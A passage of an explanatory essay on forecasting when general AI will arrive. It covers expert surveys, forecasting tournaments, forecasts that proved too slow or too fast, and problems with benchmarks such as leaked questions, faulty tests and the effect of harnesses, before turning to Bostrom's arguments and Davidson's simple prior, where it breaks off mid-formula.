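AI Impacts ran the first of these surveys in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. In 2023, they wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals. In both surveys, they asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

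The latest results are from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Each date below is the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
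| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The larger sample doesn't explain the jump, because authors from the four added venues and the original two gave similar answers.

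In another survey, from 2019, Zhang and colleagues analysed forecasts from 296 researchers and got a median of 2060. Their definition was easier to meet than that of HLMI, since machines had to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The median date was almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although an easier target should be reached sooner. This suggests that respondents give a general impression of when "human-level AI" will arrive, without paying much attention to the definition.

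Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey. They could match the answers of 49, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant in such a small group, but after three years of rapid progress, including the first large language models, these researchers if anything expected a longer wait than before.

People who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it pays respondents and that its invitations describe the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on AI risk have less reason to take part than they otherwise would. About 15% of those invited in 2023 responded, and 95% of those who started reached the last page. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to predict earlier dates, so a representative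 sample would probably have given a slightly earlier median.

The survey may have a bigger gap in its coverage of researchers at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks these researchers are under-represented because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. Only about 10% of those invited responded in 2024, and their answers were more than 18 months old when published. The answers predate almost all the progress in coding agents that led Wiblin and Cotra to change their forecasts.

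### How the question changes the date

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too, since jobs are made up of tasks. The forecast dates for tasks and occupations should therefore be close together, but in the four surveys they are between 56 and 104 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people.

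Nobody knows why people gave later dates on the occupations question than on the tasks question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out that before the occupations question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs. Also, only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

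A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts a lot. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both questions ask about the same probability distribution, so the answers should agree. In 2023, the answers from respondents given fixed years implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while the answers from those given fixed probabilities implied a 50% chance within 17. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two groups.

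Hanson's method, which extends each researcher's estimate of past progress at a constant rate, gave a median of 19 more years. In 2023, the same community therefore predicted human-level AI in 17, 19, 34 or 93 years, depending on the question.

These differences are larger than most of the changes between surveys. The changes are still informative because AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly constant, and a consistent error in the answers wouldn't hide a change over time. A single date from one survey is much less informative. The researchers surveyed probably have no definite date in mind until they are asked, so they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and suggests treating them as rough estimates.

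In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts asked about the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a pop song. On average, the predicted dates for these tasks moved one year earlier, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of the tasks were predicted to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, more than a third of the remaining wait. If researchers based their forecasts of general AI on the steps leading to it, small changes in the steps should not have moved the final date so far.

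### Panels, websites and a recent poll

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same group of specialists, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents their views alongside those of the general public. In the Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' median arrival date was 2050, assuming arrival before 2100. Given an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, this implies roughly a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, so the experts' unconditional median is some years after 2050. The median superforecaster's conditional date was 2047.

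The public expects slower progress than the experts do on 71% of the panel's questions, according to Portfolio. For example, the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median guess is 10%. But the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Metaculus forecasters give earlier dates for easier targets. In late July 2026, their median was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which must also be able to assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues note that dates for such questions had moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved later.

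Forecast dates can move later even if forecasters don't think progress has slowed. Suppose they believe, as in the example of the 20-sided die, that the expected wait is the same every year until the event happens. Their median date then moves one year later every year, even if they never change their minds. If the date moves later by less than a year each year, the wait is getting shorter. By this reasoning, AI Impacts' respondents became more optimistic about the pace of progress between 2016 and 2022, when their date hardly moved but the wait fell from 45 years to 38.

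In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. AGI in this sense is far easier to achieve than HLMI.

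These three groups make up 66% of respondents, but 52.4% also said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. The two views are consistent if someone expects the breakthrough within five years, but some of these people may not have compared their two answers. A poll of 103 people is too small to show much more than how widely opinions differ.

### Forecasts that were too slow

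In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters through the company Hypermind to predict scores on four AI tests. Two of the tests have become standard. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The forecasters competed for prize money, so they had good reason to try hard.

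| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected models to reach 52% on MATH in June 2025, so progress they thought would take almost four years took less than one. Steinhardt wrote that their forecasts had at first seemed surprisingly fast to him, and he thought most machine-learning researchers expected slower progress than he did.

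Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3% on MATH, just as the contest's first year ended. The best published score before that was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a few days earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. The timing of one laboratory's publication can therefore make a forecast for a fixed date look very good or very bad. This matters less over several years, and the forecast for 2025 was also far too low.

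The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers. The Institute checked the AI forecasts in 2025 and found that both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

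| Result by mid-2025 | Chance given by specialists | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Many of the participants underestimated this progress even though they were forecasting after Minerva's surprising results had shown how quickly models were improving at mathematics.

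The Institute's panel seemed to be behind again in 2026, when the Institute wrote that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on coding tests and time horizons. This apparent error is more relevant to today's forecasts than the earlier ones, because the panel's members had already seen ChatGPT, reasoning models and the first useful agents.

Some of the 2016 survey's forecasts can also be checked now. Its respondents expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 and to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Translation was roughly on time, and GPT-4 could write the essays in 2023. The forecast for competition mathematics was much less accurate. Respondents expected that a machine would not match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard exam for university students, until about 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek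 reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, in which the best human score was 90. The model used far more computing than an ordinary chatbot would, and the problems had been public for a year, but even allowing generously for both, the forecast was more than twenty years too late.

The same respondents thought their own job would be one of the hardest to automate. They typically estimated that a machine could replace an AI researcher in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for a surgeon. Machines have since improved faster at programming and mathematics than at manual work. AI researchers know how difficult their own work is, and perhaps underestimate how much skill surgery takes.

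### Forecasts that were too fast

The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop employee by about 2022, and robots still can't. When AI Impacts repeated its questions in 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for automating truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons were later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier. The predicted dates also moved later for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that appeared in all three surveys. Experts underestimated AI on tasks where text and computing power were enough, but often overestimated it on tasks where a machine had to act in the physical world.

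*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known recent forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best models scored about 75% that August. When the group graded the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It later raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

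*AI 2027* predicted that AI would match the best human programmers, and work far faster, in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes 35 months and ends in March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it ends between late spring 2027 and January 2028. A delay of at most a year is a small error so far for a prediction that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But most of the scenario's dramatic events come later, when AI takes over research, and nobody can check those predictions yet.

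The group graded its own work but published the comparisons so that others could check them. *AI 2027* also described just one plausible future in detail, and its authors' median dates were later than the dates in that scenario. Forecasters may have given sensible probabilities even if the path they thought most likely turns out to be somewhat too fast.

Experts have also overestimated how useful AI would be in practice. Early in 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, so the experts were wrong even about the direction of the effect, although the technology was already on sale. The programmers themselves still believed afterwards that AI had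 saved them time. The tools have since improved, and METR's newer measurements show a modest gain.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He also listed the dates by which car companies had promised driverless vehicles, many of them between 2018 and 2021, and has marked off those that passed without the promise being kept.

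His eighth review appeared in January 2026. His predictions have held up well on the whole, particularly for driverless cars. He had said that the first driverless taxis with restricted routes and hours would come to a big American city no earlier than 2022, which is about when they arrived. He had also expected that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning. He counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction, although they are a form of deep learning. He now thinks he was influenced by the hype of 2018 and that progress will be slower overall than he predicted.

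A prediction of "no earlier than 2048" can fail early but can't be confirmed before 2048, so most of Brooks's long-range predictions, including the one about a robot as clever as a dog, have not failed yet but are still unconfirmed. He also wrote about products that work reliably among ordinary people, and his sceptical record on them is weaker evidence of what a model can do on a screen. His 2018 list contained hardly anything about language, mathematics or programming, where the largest surprises came.

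### Specialists or superforecasters

Superforecasters became known for beating specialists at predicting political events. They tend to start from base rates, change their minds in small steps and distrust dramatic stories. These habits work well when most things stay roughly as they are. For example, the answer to "Will this government fall by June?" is usually no. But in the early 2020s, AI systems usually scored higher on tests than people expected.

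In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave the four AI results an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The specialists were clearly more accurate on these questions, although neither group did well. Across all the questions that had come due by 2025, including those about other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The difference may have been in how quickly each group reacts to evidence. In METR's pilot study, superforecasters gave lower odds of a sudden acceleration than AI forecasting experts did (8% against 20%). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written for governments, the estimates rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That figure presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the experts had already given 20%. If so, the superforecasters mostly doubted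 that AI would become so capable, but were fairly open to a fast acceleration if it did.

Superforecasters' views on general AI have also changed considerably. In the 2022 tournament, they gave about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI existed, while AI specialists gave around 45%. In the Institute's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' conditional median date was three years earlier than the experts'. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but there is no longer much reason to call either group more cautious.

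### From one year to several decades

Someone who predicts next year's test scores well probably knows the current trends, what the laboratories are working on and how much computing power they will soon have. A forecast for 2050 also depends on when those trends will end, what will replace them and what governments will do. A good record on test scores is little evidence of skill at predicting those things. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were more accurate on the short-range questions didn't have noticeably different views about the long-range risks.

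The limited evidence from other subjects is mixed. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts about world politics that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for forecasts about borders. Countries that want a bomb need reactors, enrichment plants and many years, so experts can look for the preparations. The data centres for general AI are also visible, but nobody knows how many more are needed.

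Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The longest forecasts in the AI Impacts series that anyone can check are ten years old and concern particular tasks. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts made twenty or thirty years ahead about anything much like general AI.

Even so, if experts keep making the same mistake, it seems reasonable to correct for it. A consistent forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give later. If forecasters who now give a 40% chance by 2050 are sure they will say 50% next year, they should say 50% today. The median in the AI Impacts series has moved earlier all three times, but this is weak evidence that it will do so again, because three moves are very few and two of them followed the same surprise, the success of large language models.

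The size of the correction depends on how much of the experts' error in forecasting test performance carries over to their forecasts of general AI. The panel's conditional median is 2050, 24 years from 2026. If test performance improves twice as fast as experts expect and the whole error carries over, the wait halves to 12 years. If half the error carries over, measured on a logarithmic scale, the wait falls by a factor of √2, to 17 years.

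| Pace on tests, compared with forecasts | None of the error carries over | Half carries over | All carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 2050 | 2046 | 2042 |
| Twice as fast | 2050 | 2043 | 2038 |
| Four times as fast | 2050 | 2038 | 2032 |

The last row corresponds roughly to Steinhardt's forecasters and MATH, the most extreme case. Using that row today would count the same evidence twice, because experts have already brought their dates forward in response to that surprise. Forecasters have also improved. At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked several hundred people, most of whom followed AI closely, to make predictions about AI in 2025. Their predictions were fairly close on most of the test scores, but they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned.

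The first row seems closer to the present situation, since the Institute thinks its panel still underestimates the speed of progress while *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated it. This makes it easy to justify moving the conditional date from 2050 to the mid-2040s, but moving it to the early 2030s requires another argument, such as the research feedback loop. A correction based on tests of mathematics and programming applies best to those skills. If the definition includes folding laundry and driving trucks, the experts' past mistakes are almost as good a reason to move the date later as earlier.

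## Whether test results show how near general AI is

Anyone who revises the experts' forecast date because models have beaten expectations on tests assumes that higher scores mean general AI is closer. People who extrapolate trends usually accept this assumption. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pace of progress in early 2026 suggested a median wait of about three years.

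Sceptics reply that tests measure what is easy to test. A test needs tasks with a clear end and an answer that a person or, preferably, a computer can mark. Much paid work has neither. It may take years, for example, to find out whether a manager was right to close a branch office. Naam thinks this biases the selection of tasks towards clear-cut ones, even in tests of programming. In 2025, Erdil pointed out that there were no good tests of remote office work or robotics, and that models would have scored very badly on such tests.

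### How long hard tests last

When MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Sarma and colleagues recount that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. The leading models soon scored so close together that the exam could hardly tell them apart. Researchers have since written much harder tests, but models have improved on those even faster.

| Test | What it contains | Best score at launch | Later score |
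|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions in many subjects | Under 10% (January 2025) | 57% without tools (April 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles with a hidden rule | Under 5% (March 2025) | About 85% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | Under 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

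These results show that AI is improving quickly, but also that each test covered less of general intelligence than a newcomer might have guessed from its difficulty. For example, *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a newer mathematics test of 68 questions associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A computer checks each proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set the Tier 4 record, solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

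A Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knows, whereas an open problem has defeated everyone who has seriously tried it. AI can therefore score 97.6% on Tier 4 problems and still have much of mathematics left to do. Its 3% on open problems is nonetheless more than a bare start, since few mathematicians could settle two of them for $600.

Two tests can also give opposite impressions of one model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, called Astra a "step-function change". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on an index that combines many tests, the same score as its predecessor. Astra was better at long projects and invented fewer facts, but it did worse on a test weighted by economic importance.

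Harder tests may become too expensive to create, even if there are still abilities left to test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's collection. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks. If nobody pays for such tests, leading models will score near 100% on every test available, whether or not they are close to general AI.

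### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug from an open-source program and runs hidden tests on its fix. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 programmers to remove bad problems, leaving a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* used this set for its prediction about coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the hidden tests reject some correct fixes in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole set, so a flawless programmer could lose up to 16 points on them.

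OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. The two faults don't simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the official fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mostly reflect better memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

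Leaks are reasonable to suspect whenever a test has been public for years. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which would be hard to do without having been trained on the exam. They also describe a dispute over FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score.

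Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, withheld some problems from OpenAI, so it could check whether access to the others helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 42% of those that it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that access to the problems explains the record.

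Some of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to Astra's 97.6% also came from correcting errors in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. A model gets no credit for solving a problem if the official answer is wrong. The corrections are still unlikely to account for most of the 60-point gain.

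### The model and the software around it

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules and the goal of a simple game by trying things. To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers from one move to the next. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize published Astra's scores with two harnesses.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
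|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories to fit its memory. This made a larger difference than any reasoning setting. OpenAI had noticed the same thing in July, when an earlier model's low scores puzzled its researchers. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two memory features on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

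Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made the same mistake, gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. That is still a huge improvement, but about 40% of the reported jump came from changing the harness. TNW also says that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

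Forecasters should use the standard figures to measure the pace of progress, because a trend is meaningful only if the test conditions stay the same. The higher figures are a better guide to what people can already do with a model, because people using it for work will leave its memory on. ARC Prize now publishes both, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

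Even the 99.9% score is limited evidence of general AI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

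### Success half the time

METR's best-known time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That is a sensible measure of progress, but a company can't rely on a model to run its payroll if it fails half the time.

An average score also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average across those attempts could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The average is useful to someone who plans to check every answer, but someone who wants to stop checking needs to know how many questions the model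 gets right every time.

In a small example from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, an older model, solved six problems in each of two runs. Four were the same both times, so it solved eight different problems in all. Epoch could truthfully have reported 8%, 13% or 17%, depending on whether it counted the problems solved in both runs, in a given run, or in at least one run.

How much a model's failure rate matters depends on how hard its answers are to check. A computer can verify a formal proof with almost no effort, so a model that fails 97 times out of 100 can still be very valuable to a mathematician. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success would be transformative and a higher success rate would be a bonus. A low average on such problems may therefore matter more than a high one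 on routine work. In medicine or accounting, however, checking an answer can take nearly as long as producing it, so the last few per cent of reliability may be worth more than all the rest.

### Partial credit

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office-style work on a computer, with about 40 minutes spent on each task. This means the model finished nearly three-quarters of the tasks only if the test gives no credit for partly finished ones. If a test has ten tasks of ten steps each and gives a point for every step, a model scores 70% whether it finishes seven tasks and can't start the other three, or completes seven steps of every task and finishes none.

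The scoring method can also change how far apart two models appear. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, when markers gave partial credit. OpenAI says its model passed more than twice as often on a legal test where one material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero.

The two tests cover different work, but the scoring alone could produce this difference, for the same reason that all-or-nothing tests can make skills seem to appear suddenly. If a legal brief has 20 requirements, a model that meets each one 90% of the time will meet all of them in 12% of cases, while a model that meets each one 95.5% of the time will do so in 40%.

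### What happens at work

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what people get done with AI. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and the models they used did well on coding tests.

METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 coding tasks from software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use. It typically lacked proper tests or documentation, or was too untidy for a maintainer to accept. A benchmark that only ran the tests would have counted all the code that passed as a success.

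In METR's follow-up study, which used newer tools, programmers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took about 4% less, although either result could be due to chance. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the true time saving is probably larger.

Studies that count output find bigger effects. In a 2026 study, He and colleagues reported that code contributions were 2.09 times their baseline. The same year, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but had increased releases of finished software by only 30%, and they found no matching increase in downloads.

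A release also takes work other than writing code, which could explain the whole difference. If coding activity is 2.8 times as high because writing code takes 1/2.8 of the time, and nothing else gets faster, releases rise by 30% when writing code made up 36% of the original work. That share is quite plausible for professional software. Downloads are a harder test, because users have limited time for new programs and better software might mostly replace other software, so flat downloads don't show that the new releases are bad.

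Naam uses figures from inside the AI companies to argue that the tests are seriously misleading. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the METR trend.

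These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and Naam accepts that a specialist who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. On that assumption, the remaining differences are about fourfold and threefold, or two doublings at most. The slow growth is a bigger problem for extrapolation. Staff may give a model harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hide some of its progress, but only a large change in their habits would hide several months of rapid growth.

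Workers' estimates of how productive AI makes them do not help much in deciding who is right. The Indian Express reports that in METR's November study of Anthropic, staff with access to the company's best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, but Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

### Missing ability or slow adoption

The gap between test scores and useful output has two common explanations. Models may still lack abilities that the tests don't measure, such as choosing what to build or noticing that a correct change will confuse the next programmer. Or models may already be good enough, but companies have not changed their reviews, approvals and job descriptions to make use of them, much as some factories replaced the steam engine with a single electric motor and kept everything else the same.

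Each explanation has some direct evidence. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. No customer, regulator or old procedure stood in the way, so the models seem to have lacked the ability. Changing two settings tripled OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the same model, which is evidence for the other explanation, that people had been getting much less out of the model than it could do.

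An experiment could separate the two by having a hundred software companies use the same model for two years. If slow adoption is the problem, their releases should keep increasing as they reorganise. If the model lacks some ability, the gains should level off once staff have learned to use it, and rise again only when a better model arrives. In practice, companies switch models every few months, so it would be easier to compare old companies with new ones. A company founded this year around AI agents has few old procedures to change. If its releases also lag far behind its code output, adoption isn't the main obstacle.

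Forecasting general AI is harder still because most of the work that holds up a release, such as reviewing code or deciding whether a feature is worth having, is itself cognitive work. A company may keep people in those jobs because models do them badly, or because nobody has dared to let a model try. The most useful evidence would come from a company that let a model review and release a random half of its changes, then counted the faults customers found in each half.

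## How to judge a claim that general AI is decades away

Until a company runs an experiment like that, people can use the gap between test scores and finished work to support either side, and many take it to mean that general AI is decades away. They may be right, but Muehlhauser suspects that forecasters who know little about a technology usually put it 10 to 50 years ahead, because a shorter forecast would require a clear path and a longer one would sound overconfident. Readers who aren't experts can still ask what the claim is based on. Two common reasons are that nobody knows how to build general AI and that seventy years of attempts have failed.

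### Nobody knows how to build it

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) saw "no warrant for dismissing" the possibility that machines would be cleverer than people within fifty years, though he accepted that nobody had built anything resembling a generally intelligent machine and that the problem might be too hard for human brains. He argued that anyone who describes the world of 2050 and leaves out human-level AI is making a big assumption that could easily be false. A confident claim that general AI is decades away therefore needs evidence as much as a confident claim that it will arrive soon.

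The journal *Futures* published the essay in 2003 with comments from five critics, and Bostrom answered them in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. Ellen Jenkins thought he had confused progress towards the field's modest goals with progress towards its ambitious ones. He replied that he knew most researchers were working on smaller problems, and that his argument didn't depend on what they were aiming for.

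Jerry Ravetz made a more practical objection. He wrote that anyone who knows how often computer systems malfunction is soon cured of "fantasies about those Turing machines just getting smarter and smarter". Bostrom took this to mean that as programs grow, their bulk and bugs cancel out the benefits of faster computers. Bostrom replied that this applied at most to classical AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, and that even classical AI was making some progress. A brain works quite reliably although its neurons don't, so a program built on similar principles could tolerate errors.

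Today's neural networks support Bostrom on this point. Developers often round a trained network's numbers to save memory, and the network usually works almost as well, whereas an ordinary program with one wrong character may not run at all. But a network that tolerates small internal errors can still give wrong answers, and companies can't yet leave today's models to do most jobs unsupervised.

In his reply to the critics, Bostrom said that people should give "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years. This is stronger than saying that nobody should dismiss the possibility. Someone who gives it a 3% chance hasn't dismissed it, and we can't work out whether 3% or 40% is more reasonable just from the fact that we don't know how to build general AI. Bostrom based his stronger claim on the expectation that computers would soon be fast enough and that neuroscientists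 would soon understand enough about the brain to copy its methods. He was right about the computers but too optimistic about the neuroscience.

### Seventy years of failure

Like Moravec, Bostrom blamed AI's early failures on slow computers. He added in 1998 that the programs of the 1970s had been about as intelligent as insects because their hardware allowed no more. He thought the failures showed that the pioneers had underestimated the problem, but not that later researchers with better machines would fail too.

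If slow hardware had been the only obstacle, general AI should have arrived soon after supercomputers passed the lower estimate of a human brain's computing power in 2005, but it didn't. According to Muehlhauser's report, computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while by 2016, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survived outdoors, found its own energy and worked with others to build a home. That failure also makes it doubtful that the programs of the 1970s were as intelligent as insects.

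Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to ignore most of the failures before about 2005, but not the later ones.

### Turning failures into a probability

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who had lived in isolation since 1956, when the field held its founding conference. Once a year, this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built general AI yet. Davidson asked how likely this person should consider general AI to be built. He called the answer a prior, a probability to start from before looking at more specific evidence.

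The simplest version treats each year as one attempt. If the first year's chance of success was f and n years have failed, next year's chance is

1/(1/f + n)

If f is 1/300, for example, it's as though the person had already seen one success in 300 imaginary attempts. After 70 real failures, that becomes one success in 370 attempts, so next year's chance is 1/370. The chance of success at some point in the next k years is

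k/(1/f + n + k − 1)

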